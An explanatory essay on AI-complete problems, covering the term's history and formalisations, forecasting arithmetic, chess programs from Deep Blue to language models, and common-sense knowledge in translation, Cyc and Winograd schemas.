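# AI-complete problems and the claim that one capability unlocks the rest

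## What it means to call a problem AI-complete

Researchers call a problem *AI-complete* when they think that only a system with general, human-level intelligence could solve it. Such a system could handle roughly the range of cognitive tasks that people handle, including unfamiliar ones. If a problem really is AI-complete, a machine that solves it can do the rest of those tasks too, and a forecaster who wants to know when machines will match people at all of them need only watch that one problem. Since the 1950s researchers have proposed chess, translation, vision and ordinary conversation as AI-complete problems. Recent candidates include reliability on long tasks, learning on the job and the automation of AI research itself.

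Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist, coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s on the model of "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. Erik Mueller used it in his 1987 doctoral dissertation, where he wrote that daydreaming was "but one more AI-complete problem" and that anyone who could solve one problem in AI could solve all the others. A year later John Mallery made the same conjecture about foreign policy.

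Eric Raymond added the term "AI-complete" to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, in 1991. The entry defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution "presupposes a solution to the 'strong AI problem'", which means building a human-level intelligence, or more bluntly as one that is "just too hard". Raymond gave two examples, a system that sees as well as a human and a system that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. He wrote that both may look like separate modules, but that every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" they seemed to require. The 1993 and 2003 editions repeat that sentence, changing only the year in brackets.

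Coping with unexpected circumstances became the third standard example. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied hand-written rules within a narrow field, could handle simple versions of hard problems but failed in situations their authors had not foreseen. A person in the same position knows what the things around them are, why they are there and what they are likely to do. Many researchers concluded that handling surprises requires all of that background knowledge, so nobody could fully solve any real-world problem on its own.

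### Reduction and NP-completeness

The analogy behind the name rests on the *reduction*, a recipe for solving one problem with a solver for another. Suppose a program takes a list of who knows whom and finds a group of a given size in which everybody knows everybody. To find a group of mutual strangers instead, we can rewrite the list so that acquaintances become strangers and strangers become acquaintances, then run the same program on it. The group it finds is the answer. The rewriting takes *polynomial time*, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the list. A fast program for the first problem therefore gives a fast program for the second.

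NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, however long it may take to find one. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that 21 problems are NP-complete, and computer scientists have since added many more. It is a theorem that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them, though nobody has found such a method and most specialists doubt that one exists. Mueller claimed that the problems of AI are related in the same way.

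### Attempts at a formal definition

Several researchers have tried to give AI-completeness the same footing. In 2003, Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who devised CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs), proposed a definition for computer security. Under their definition, an AI problem is hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that a solution is hard to find, which makes hardness partly a matter of their opinion.

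*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) takes a different approach by adding a human to the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Theorists often attach an *oracle* to a Turing machine, an imaginary device that returns the correct answer to certain questions in a single step. Shahaf and Amir use a human as the oracle. In the simplest version the human answers instantly and correctly. In more realistic versions the human takes time that depends on the length of the question, or is right only with some probability, or does better for pay. The theory then classifies problems by how much of the work the machine and the human each do. Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer project, divides work in this way, with software that recognises the text of scanned books and people who correct its errors. According to the University of Illinois' *Eyal Amir*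 profile, Amir complained that researchers had cut hard problems into pieces and solved the pieces in isolation. He wanted a theory that related the problems to one another.

Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, built on this in 2012 and came closest to copying the definition of NP-completeness. He imagined a function, HumanBest, that can compute whatever at least one human mind can compute. An *AI problem* is any problem that this function can solve. A problem C is AI-complete if

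1. C is itself an AI problem, and
2. some polynomial-time procedure converts any AI problem into C.

Yampolskiy's first candidate was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden party and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. People can pass it, so it meets condition 1. It also meets condition 2, because the judge can type the input of any problem people can solve as a question and expect the solution as the reply. This conversion takes almost no work, so the Turing test is AI-complete.

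More results follow by chaining. A machine that answers questions as well as a human could pass the Turing test, because a program could give it each of the judge's remarks as a question, with the earlier conversation attached. A machine that understands speech could do the question answering, because text-to-speech software could read the questions aloud to it. The same approach fails for chess, because a starting position on a standard board holds too little information to encode an arbitrary question. This works only in the other direction, since one can put a chess problem to a machine that passes the Turing test.

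Condition 2 is the weak point for the Turing test. To pass, a machine has to be hard to tell from a person, and people get a lot of things wrong. If the judge asks for a proof that only five living mathematicians could find, "no idea" is a human reply. Turing made a related point in 1950, that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because its accuracy would give it away (recounted in Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*). But the reduction needs correct answers to every question that any human could answer. Trazzi and Yampolskiy state the result for "most" problems of interest in one place and for all AI problems in another.

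The argument becomes sound if the judge demands the best human answer on every subject. But passing the test then means being able to do whatever any person can do, so every problem humans can solve reduces to it by construction. The argument does little to answer the more interesting question of whether solving a problem that looks narrow, such as vision or translation, would also solve the rest.

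### Where the analogy breaks

Most people who call a problem AI-complete have no reduction to support the claim. By 2012 researchers had conjectured in published papers that word-sense disambiguation (working out which meaning of a word a writer intends), dreaming, and the upkeep of biomedical vocabularies were AI-complete. Contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, observe that people mostly use the term to describe a problem's difficulty qualitatively, despite attempts to formalise it.

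Claims that a problem is AI-complete usually rest on plausibility arguments rather than proofs. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article first published in the early 1990s, Stuart Shapiro defined an area as AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program, then considered the areas one at a time. He argued that people have put, or could put, virtually all human knowledge into words, and that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so he concluded that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. This conclusion assumes that a system with the knowledge can also use it for every purpose, which is the point in dispute.

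He argues that correct interpretation of images implies general intelligence "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough". Under that condition the implication holds, because a photograph of a page with a question written on it is an image, and if interpreting it includes answering the question, any question can be turned into a vision problem. If interpreting only means naming the objects in the picture, this reduction isn't available. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on how broadly the problem is defined, which informal claims rarely settle.

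A reduction holds for a whole problem, because the converted questions could be any of its instances. A benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) covers only a few hundred or a few thousand instances, of a kind its designers thought of. So even when a reduction is genuine, a high benchmark score doesn't by itself show that a system can solve the other problems. Yampolskiy's reduction for question answering, for example, works only if questions may refer back to earlier ones. If every question must stand alone, he writes, the problem is "readily solvable" by systems such as IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

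NP-complete problems also have a gap between the instances people usually meet and the hardest ones. Engineers checking chip designs routinely solve very large instances of satisfiability, a textbook NP-complete problem. Their programs exploit regularities in those instances, and nobody regards them as a fast method for all of NP. Taken seriously, the analogy with NP-completeness therefore suggests that AI systems would do well on most everyday instances of an AI-complete problem long before they had general intelligence.

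### Requirement, spillover and production

People who say that solving one problem would make it possible to solve the rest can mean different things, and Shapiro's article has examples of each meaning.

- The *requirement claim* is that solving the problem takes general intelligence. Raymond's word "presupposes" expresses this claim, and so does Shapiro's remark that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge.
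- The *spillover claim* is that a system which solves the problem will thereby be able to do the other tasks too. Shapiro's "complete natural language system" that is also a complete intelligent system is a case of it.
- The *production claim* is that people can use a system which does one task well to build whatever does the others. Shapiro asked why anyone should build an intelligent system when they could build a learning system and "send it to school".

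Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* also has the production claim, in the question whether solving some class of problem would let people build an intelligent machine "as a byproduct". Yampolskiy's treatment of programming is a more exact version. A perfect programmer need not be able to hold a conversation, because one can ask it to write a program that replies to the judge as an average human would. (He classed programming as *AI-hard*, meaning at least as hard as an AI-complete problem, since some programming assignments are beyond any human.)

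The requirement claim implies the spillover claim: if a problem takes general intelligence, then whatever solves it has general intelligence and can do the rest. The converse doesn't hold in practice. Engineers may solve a problem with a very general method that also handles many other tasks, even though a narrow method would have worked. The spillover is then real, but the requirement claim is false. The production claim is independent of both and is the only one of the three that allows for a delay, since somebody has to do the building.

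If a system seems to solve the problem but cannot do the rest, then either the requirement claim was false, because the problem had a narrow solution that the claim's proponents had not imagined, or the system has not fully solved the problem and will fail on instances the testers left out. In most historical cases, critics and defenders of AI-completeness claims disagree about which explanation is right. The first fits chess, since chess programs beat every human player and can do nothing else, yet hardly anyone argues that chess remains unsolved. The second is much more plausible for vision or conversation, where the test may have been too easy.

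That reply can also make the requirement claim true by definition. If the only acceptable evidence that a machine has fully solved language is that it can do everything else, the claim can't be disproved, and it is useless for prediction because nobody could recognise the solution before the rest had arrived. To avoid this, defenders would have to say in advance which instances they mean. People in the field have long changed the criteria afterwards, and Shapiro described a version of this habit. If AI is the attempt to make computers do what only people could do until recently, each success drops out of the subject, and "AI is left with only its failures". His example was SAINT, James Slagle's program for symbolic integration, which solved problems at the level of first-year calculus students. It counted as AI when Slagle wrote it. Commercial software later did far more, but many people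 did not regard it as a product of AI research.

### What is at stake for forecasts

Take twenty tasks that AI systems cannot yet do, and a forecaster who gives each one a 90% chance of falling by a certain date. If the tasks are independent, so that success on one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that all twenty fall is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

If instead all twenty wait on a single cause, they fall together or not at all, and the chance is 90%.

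Both forecasters give the same probability for each task, and both expect machines to be able to do eighteen of the twenty on average. Even if the tasks are independent, there is a 68% chance that machines will be able to do at least eighteen. The forecasters disagree almost entirely about the last one or two, which matters to anyone asking when machines will be able to do *all* of something. For the full set of independent tasks to have a 90% chance, each task would need a probability of about 99.5%. The independent forecast also depends on how finely someone has divided the work. At 90% per task, the chance for the full set is 35% with ten tasks and 1.5% with forty, while the forecast from a single cause stays the same however many tasks there are.

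Most views fall somewhere between treating the tasks as independent and treating them as one problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one advance solves all twenty tasks by the date, and that without it each task has an independent 80% chance of being solved. Each task still has a 90% chance overall, since $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. The chance that all twenty are solved is about 51%, and nearly all of that comes from the shared advance. So someone who expects the remaining gaps to close together is in effect forecasting one event, and has to explain why that event would reach every task on the list.

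A proven spillover claim about one of the twenty would be such a reason. The production claim is a weaker reason, because after the first success each of the other nineteen tasks would still need its own data, engineering and testing, and any of them could still be unsolved on that date. Tasks can also be solved at around the same time without any of them being AI-complete, because the same companies are funding work on all of them.

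## Chess

Chess attracted the founders of AI because people thought strong players were clever and because nobody could dispute who had won a game. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first chess programs, suggested that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". This implies that playing chess well requires the abilities at the core of human thought, though the word "seem" softens the claim.

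The number of possible positions in chess made the claim reasonable at the time. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, calculated that a program looking three moves ahead for each player would have to consider about a billion positions, far too many for the computers of the day. He therefore expected good programs to use rules of thumb to pick out a few promising moves, as he thought experienced players did. Anyone who found those rules would have learned how people cope with problems too big to calculate, as most problems are. Shannon granted that computer chess had no practical importance, but, as Hoekenga (2007) recounts in *Mind over Machine*, he hoped it would "act as a wedge in attacking other problems of greater significance", which is a version of the production claim.

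In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), a lecture Simon had given in November 1957, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" unless the rules kept it out. They also predicted that in the same period a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their reasoning. Computers could already solve problems that people can state in numbers, but they could not help an executive find the words for a sick-leave policy. Simon and Newell thought that programs using rules of thumb had begun to close this gap, and that machines would in time handle the whole range of problems that human minds do.

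Douglas Hofstadter went further in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, speculating that programs able to beat anyone "will not be exclusively chess programs. They will be programs of general intelligence". Asked for a game, such a program might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. After beating a forerunner of Deep Blue in 1989, world champion Garry Kasparov said, according to Hoekenga, that a computer able to beat the champion could also write the best plays and "know everything about history and literature and people". He thought that was impossible, so he concluded that no computer would beat the champion.

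The chess forecast came true thirty years late. According to *Computer Chess*, an article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's* from about the end of 1993, Simon's defence was that he had assumed more researchers would work on the problem, so the ten years of effort had not yet passed. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", bet the Scottish champion David Levy in 1968 that a program would beat him within ten years, and lost. Extrapolating past ratings gave the right year for chess, but no information about any other task. The *Dr. Dobb's* article fitted straight lines to the ratings and found that programs had gained about 40 points a year and the best humans about two, so the lines would cross in 1997 at a rating of about 2,820. The article predicted that IBM's new hardware would get there sooner, perhaps in 1994.

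### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who designed the machine, describe it in *Deep Blue* (2001) in enough detail to show where its strength came from.

Like nearly all chess programs before it, Deep Blue searched a tree of possible moves. Such a program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, down to some depth. It scores each position at that depth and works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. It then plays the move with the highest resulting score. Chess players count depth in *plies*, where one ply is a move by one side.

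The tree grows very fast, and *alpha-beta pruning* keeps it manageable. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead whatever the opponent does. It turns to move B and finds a reply that wins its queen. It can drop B at once without examining the other replies, because the opponent already has one good enough to make B worse than A. This shortcut never changes the answer, and it saves most when the program tries strong moves first, which is why Deep Blue's chips generated captures before quiet moves. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, a full search to 12 plies and a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search compare as follows:

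$$35^{12} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{18} \text{ positions} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \times 35^{6} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{9} \text{ positions.}$$

Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. (Newspapers usually gave 200 million, which Campbell and colleagues report only for quiet positions.) At 126 million a second, searching every line 12 plies deep, with about 35 legal moves per position, would take about 850 years. Alpha-beta pruning with perfect move ordering would reduce that to about half a minute. No program orders its moves perfectly, but the calculation explains how a three-minute search could cover every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies.

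Deep Blue searched further along lines in which one side has few sensible replies, such as a series of checks. Each forcing move added a fraction of a ply in credit, and the program searched a line more deeply once it had enough credit. The designers estimate that some lines reached about 40 plies. They adopted this approach after an earlier machine lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who had clearly seen further ahead.

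Deep Blue's speed came from 480 chips that IBM had designed only for chess, each able to examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Thirty ordinary processors controlled the chips. A master processor searched the top of the tree and handed positions to the other 29, which searched a few plies more and left the last four or five, along with any captures still in progress, to the chips. Each chip generated moves with an eight-by-eight array of circuits, one for each square of the board. The chips spent much of their time waiting or duplicating work, and the designers estimated the efficiency of the whole system at roughly 8 to 12%.

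The scores at the bottom of the tree came from an *evaluation function*, a sum of values for about 8,000 features of a position. Some features are simple, such as a particular piece on a particular square, but others took a lot of chess knowledge to define. For example, a rook is worth more on an open file (a column of the board with no pawns in its way), and it gets about half that extra value if the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn. The designers call the half-value rule critically important in the second game. They created and tuned the large majority of the features by hand, and worked mostly on this function between losing to Kasparov in 1996 and beating him in 1997. Grandmasters also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and a database of 700,000 grandmaster games influenced the choice of moves in positions the book didn't cover.

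Almost none of this is useful for other tasks. The 8,000 features are facts about chess, and the chips can generate only chess moves. The search method is more general, but it works only when a program can list every option, work out exactly what each leads to and score the result. Drafting a sick-leave policy meets none of these conditions. Deep Blue could not even talk about chess. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out after the 1996 match, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, that it could not answer "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square could reach a white one.

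Some of the engineering was useful outside chess. Hoekenga traces IBM's Blue Gene machines, which laboratories used to simulate nuclear explosions, back to Deep Blue's computer family. Cilk, a programming language that an MIT group developed partly through work on chess, was later used in linear algebra and biology. These advances helped people run large calculations, but they did not give a machine any of the other abilities on Kasparov's list.

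### One method, several games

By 2007 some researchers had shifted their hopes to Go, a board game with far more possible moves than chess and no simple way to score a position. David Stork, a pattern recognition specialist, told Hoekenga that a champion Go program would need better pattern recognition and learning from many games, and that these would reveal more about human thinking than raw search had. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the leading player Lee Sedol in 2016, did use the methods he predicted, with neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself.

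Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these to choose which lines to explore, and the program plays against itself using the moves the search prefers. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the games' results, which improves later searches. According to Sereda's *LLMs and path autonomy*, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8, then one of the strongest chess engines, after four hours of training. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

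DeepMind used the same procedure to train programs that reached championship strength in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Adapting Deep Blue to a new game would have required new chips and thousands of new features. A later program, MuZero, was not given the rules either and learned from experience how each game works. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network's outputs correspond to 4,672 ways of moving a piece on a chessboard, and it cannot take a Go position as input. Although the method was general across board games, each system it produced was about as narrow as Deep Blue. Playing a fourth game required running the training again, so AlphaZero supports the production claim only for games that a computer can simulate perfectly and play millions of times.

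### Language models at the chessboard

General-purpose language models, by contrast, can answer Davis's questions about bishops and checkmate and talk about poetry, but they play chess badly. A column in The Spectator described a "cascade of elementary blunders and illegal moves" when people first had ChatGPT play in late 2022.

*LLM Chess* (2025) ranked more than 50 models by their games against an opponent that picks legal moves at random, and many leading models still struggled to finish games or win consistently. Models trained to reason at length before answering did clearly better. According to the *LLM Chess* leaderboard, most models in 2024 either broke the rules or played on to the 200-move limit, and the reasoning models of 2025 largely avoided both problems. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in over 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs, and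 some lost to random play.

Chess ratings put numbers on the gap. Under the Elo system, a player with rating $R_A$ facing one with rating $R_B$ should score on average

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points is worth about 0.76. *Deep Research Report*, an online compilation of chess ratings, lists OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at 758 on the *LLM Chess* scale in 2025, although Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, put it at about 1,200 after watching it in a tournament. A public leaderboard in July 2026 had Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place at 1,149, with at most 8.5% of its games ending in an illegal move. For comparison, Hoekenga gives about 1,200 as the median for American tournament players and 2,851 as Kasparov's peak. If these scales matched, which they do only roughly, the best model on that leaderboard would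 score one point against Kasparov in about 18,000 games.

The models' strength at chess depends heavily on how much chess they trained on. The same compilation rates GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model much weaker than o3 at almost everything else, at about 1,750. Its likely advantage is that it continues text, and its training data probably included many records of chess games. *ChessArena* reports that extra chess training brought Qwen3-8B, a small open model, close to much larger reasoning models. General progress also helps, as the improvement from 2024 to 2025 shows, but a modest amount of chess training seems to help as much.

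These results don't refute Hofstadter's claim that a champion program would be generally intelligent, because he didn't claim that every intelligent program would play well. Many intelligent people play chess badly, but few who can explain the rules move a bishop through a pawn, so the results do weaken the idea behind his claim, that chess skill grows out of a general capacity to think. The tests also require the model to choose every move itself. A model with access to a computer could run Stockfish and beat any human player, and whether that counts as playing chess depends on what the tester wants to know.

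### The defenders' replies

McCarthy had long called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists used to work out the rules of inheritance. In a 1997 review in *Science* he complained that researchers had turned computer chess into a sport, as if geneticists had bred fruit flies to win races. The history partly supports him. In the 1960s a selective program that he had brought from MIT to Stanford lost a nine-month match by telegraph to a brute-force program from Moscow, and over the next decades designers who wanted to win also used brute force. After Deep Blue won, according to Hoekenga, sponsors lost interest and the MIT chess group broke up, though a field that valued chess for what it could teach about thought would have had more reason to continue.

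This reply fails as a defence of the requirement claim, though. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote of a *successful* chess machine, and Deep Blue was one. McCarthy argues that researchers who set out to learn how people choose moves would have learned something about thinking in general. That may well be true, but it concerns a research programme and gives no reason to expect other abilities from a machine that wins at chess.

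In 1996 Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't, much as one can fly without flapping wings. In later interviews he dismissed Deep Blue's play as showing nothing about how people play or how Kasparov understands a position. This replaced his earlier claim about what chess requires with an interest in human thinking, which Deep Blue's designers never claimed to explain.

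Davis agreed that Deep Blue had disproved the 1979 speculation, but argued that Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping outside the game to find and exploit the machine's weaknesses. Davis allowed that a later program might defeat even this ability, and a year later one did. His remaining claim, that a reasoner who can abstract is far more adaptable than one who can't, is hard to dispute but isn't specific to chess.

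A defender of the claim could argue that playing like a champion takes general intelligence if the player may examine only as many positions as a person does. DeepMind came close to testing this in 2024, when its researchers trained a network on positions scored by Stockfish and had it choose moves without tree search. The compilation of ratings lists the network at 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, and it does nothing but play chess. The defender could instead limit how many games the player may practice. AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for forty years would play about 146,000. As far as is publicly known, no program has reached championship strength from the rules and so little experience, so this version of the claim has not been refuted. But it is a claim about learning quickly, which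 could also be tested outside chess.

### The AI effect

After a success like Deep Blue's, people tend to decide that the task never took intelligence, a habit Shapiro complained of and researchers call the *AI effect*. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up in the quip that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Henry Lieberman of MIT gave Hoekenga the example of software that reads printed text, which counted as AI while it was hard and stopped counting when it came free with every scanner. IBM itself said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence because it did not imitate human thought. The computer scientist Richard Korf objected at the time, since Deep Blue relied on tree search, a classic AI technique.

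Whether the redefinition is fair depends on what people used the task to show. Before computers, every chess player was a person, so strong play was a safe sign that the player could also read, plan and hold a conversation. Deep Blue showed that this inference fails for machines. Someone who stops treating chess as evidence of general intelligence for that reason has corrected a mistake.

More than three years before the match, the *Dr. Dobb's* article asked what a win would mean for other areas of AI and answered "Sadly, not much", because brute force would not scale up to robotics or expert systems. That objection came before the result, whereas Kasparov had named chess as the test himself and withdrew it only after he lost.

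Some versions of the redefinition are always unfair. One is to call a program "just computation" once we understand how it works. Every program is computation, so that objection would rule out any machine, including one that could do everything a person can. Another is to deny that Deep Blue did anything difficult, when researchers had failed for forty years to do what it did.

Dropping chess from the list of AI-complete problems is also a reason to be less confident about whatever replaces it, though people tend to overlook this. If chess had a narrow solution, other problems that seem to need general intelligence may have one too.

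## Common-sense knowledge: machine translation, Cyc and the Winograd schemas

A translation program seems to need many facts about the world, whereas a chess program needs none beyond the board. Some of these facts are so obvious that nobody bothers to write them down, such as that a toy box is bigger than a fountain pen. Researchers call this everyday knowledge *common sense*. From around 1960, many of them came to think that the lack of it held machines back in translation, conversation, vision and robotics. Common sense thus became the first explicit candidate for a *missing capability*, an ability whose absence in AI systems supposedly holds back many tasks.

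### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made his case with a story about a child. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that *pen* has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. French has different words for the two, so a translator into French has to choose.

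Every competent reader chooses the playpen, usually without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel attributes this to readers knowing roughly how big these things are. A toy box is larger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, so it can only be inside the playpen. Neither a dictionary nor a grammar contains this information.

Many of Bar-Hillel's colleagues believed that a program could determine a word's meaning from the words around it. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum did much to start research on machine translation, had suggested that this would always work given enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this holds for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. A machine could process the whole book and still have no information about the size of a playpen. Lists of associated words can even cause errors. A program that links *pen* with *inkstand*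 will correctly translate "The pen was in the inkstand" but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen."

When Bar-Hillel put this to other researchers, they asked why the machine could not be given the knowledge. He replied that it would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

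This is a requirement claim about translation, but Bar-Hillel used it to argue for lowering the goal. He granted that a scientific article might contain no sentence like the one about the box. But he argued that as long as such sentences sometimes appear, a service that promises human-quality translation has to employ a person to correct the output. He wanted researchers to accept this and build good aids for translators.

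He also thought that partial success made the remaining work look smaller than it was. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four cuts this to $3^4 = 81$, which looks like nearly all of the work. Bar-Hillel expected the rest to take many times the effort already spent, and thought a few percent could never be done. Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that fully automatic translation "will never approach" the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts, and counted himself in a small but growing minority.

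### Translation in 2025 and 2026

Machines now often translate as well as professionals. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual competition in which professional annotators mark errors and, for most language pairs, score each passage from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, finished in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs. In 10 of those it matched or beat the human translation. The human translation made the top group in only 6 of the 15 pairs for which there was one.

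| From English into | Best machine system | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |

Only scores within a row are comparable, because different annotators judged each language. The organisers add that their professional translators' work was not necessarily checked the way a sworn or published translation is, and that annotators may simply have preferred the machines' style.

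Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, re-examined earlier WMT rounds and found that the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), which divides the comparison by type of error, reports that machines are ahead of the human translation on accuracy and clearly behind on fluency. Choosing the wrong sense of *pen* is an accuracy error, so machines now compare best with people on the kind of mistake that Bar-Hillel thought they could never learn to avoid. By the 2026 round, according to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators were scoring a set of machine-built reference translations as an ordinary entrant.

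Skill at translation doesn't always extend even from one language pair to another. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a specialised 2025 entrant, scored 88.2 on English to Chinese, ahead of Gemini's 83.8, but only 1.7 on English to Bhojpuri, presumably because its developers hadn't prepared it for that language. No system averaged above 12 on English to Maasai, although the annotators for that pair hardly agreed. Kocmi and colleagues also report that the strongest systems still have trouble with unusual input, specialised terms and grammatical gender.

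Most entrants in 2025 built on large language models, which have absorbed a wide range of general knowledge. This fits Bar-Hillel's view that good translation needs such knowledge, but he was wrong to assume that nobody could give it to a machine. His own sentence is no longer much of a test, because it has been in print, with the answer explained, for more than sixty years.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat spent four decades building the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. His earlier program Eurisko, which applied and revised rules of thumb to look for discoveries, had won tournaments with tactics that no human player had thought of. According to Yuxi Liu's history of Cyc, such programs started well but would "run out of steam" once they had used up their initial rules. Lenat concluded that they needed a broad base of common sense. In 1984 he left Stanford for an industrial research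 consortium and began work on Cyc (short for "encyclopedia"). Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* describes his team as philosophers, linguists and computer scientists.

In *CYC*, an article on the project's first decade, Lenat (1995) explained why a machine could not start by learning common sense from books. Books, even those for children, leave out facts that any reader knows and would find confusing or insulting to be told. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. A program without such knowledge would understand little of what it read. Lenat therefore planned to have people enter the knowledge by hand, which he compared to priming a pump, until the program had enough to make sense of ordinary text. It would then learn by reading and eventually by running its own experiments.

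The plan for Cyc assumed that common-sense knowledge would produce other capabilities once there was enough of it. Nobody knew how much was enough. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the effort would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that.

Cyc's design also partly answered Bar-Hillel's argument about the chairs. The staff wrote general rules in a formal logic, and the program could derive particular facts from them, so the staff did not have to enter every fact. By 1995 they had entered about a million rules covering 100,000 concepts, and Cyc had inferred and stored millions of further facts.

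Liu puts Cyc's eventual size at about 30 million assertions, after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary that circulated on a researchers' mailing list, gives similar figures, with 25 million rules. Compared with the 1995 article, these numbers suggest that Cyc never reached a threshold where it began to learn by itself. The first million rules took about a person-century, or some 10,000 rules per person-year. Over the whole project, the rate was between 12,500 and 15,000. If Cyc had begun to learn by itself, its knowledge should have grown far faster than its staff's hours. The comparison is rough, since the sources may count different things.

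Cyc did produce a working system. Lenat set up Cycorp to develop and sell it, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported its makers' view that it was ready for general use after 31 years. It could conclude that Isaac Newton was no longer alive and that an apple would fall if someone let go of it. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later at Google, credits it with many new ideas. But it never reached the stage of educating itself, and Liu judges that the project failed. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, the psychologist Gary Marcus defends the project's aim but not its method, arguing that somebody still has to get machines to represent and reason about common sense.

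### One word changed

If machines lacked common sense, researchers needed a way to tell when one had acquired it. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test, the Winograd schema challenge, in 2010. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reviews its history. Ernest Davis wrote most of the test sentences, so the review partly describes a prediction that its own authors got wrong.

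A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, where the change switches what a pronoun refers to. The name honours Terry Winograd, who used such a pair in his doctoral thesis of 1972. Levesque's best-known schema starts with this sentence:

> The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know that a thing doesn't fit in a container when the thing is too big or the container is too small. Readers apply the same knowledge to Bar-Hillel's example of the box and the pen. Translators need it too, because the German word for "it" depends on the gender of the noun, so a translator has to work out what "it" refers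 to before choosing a word.

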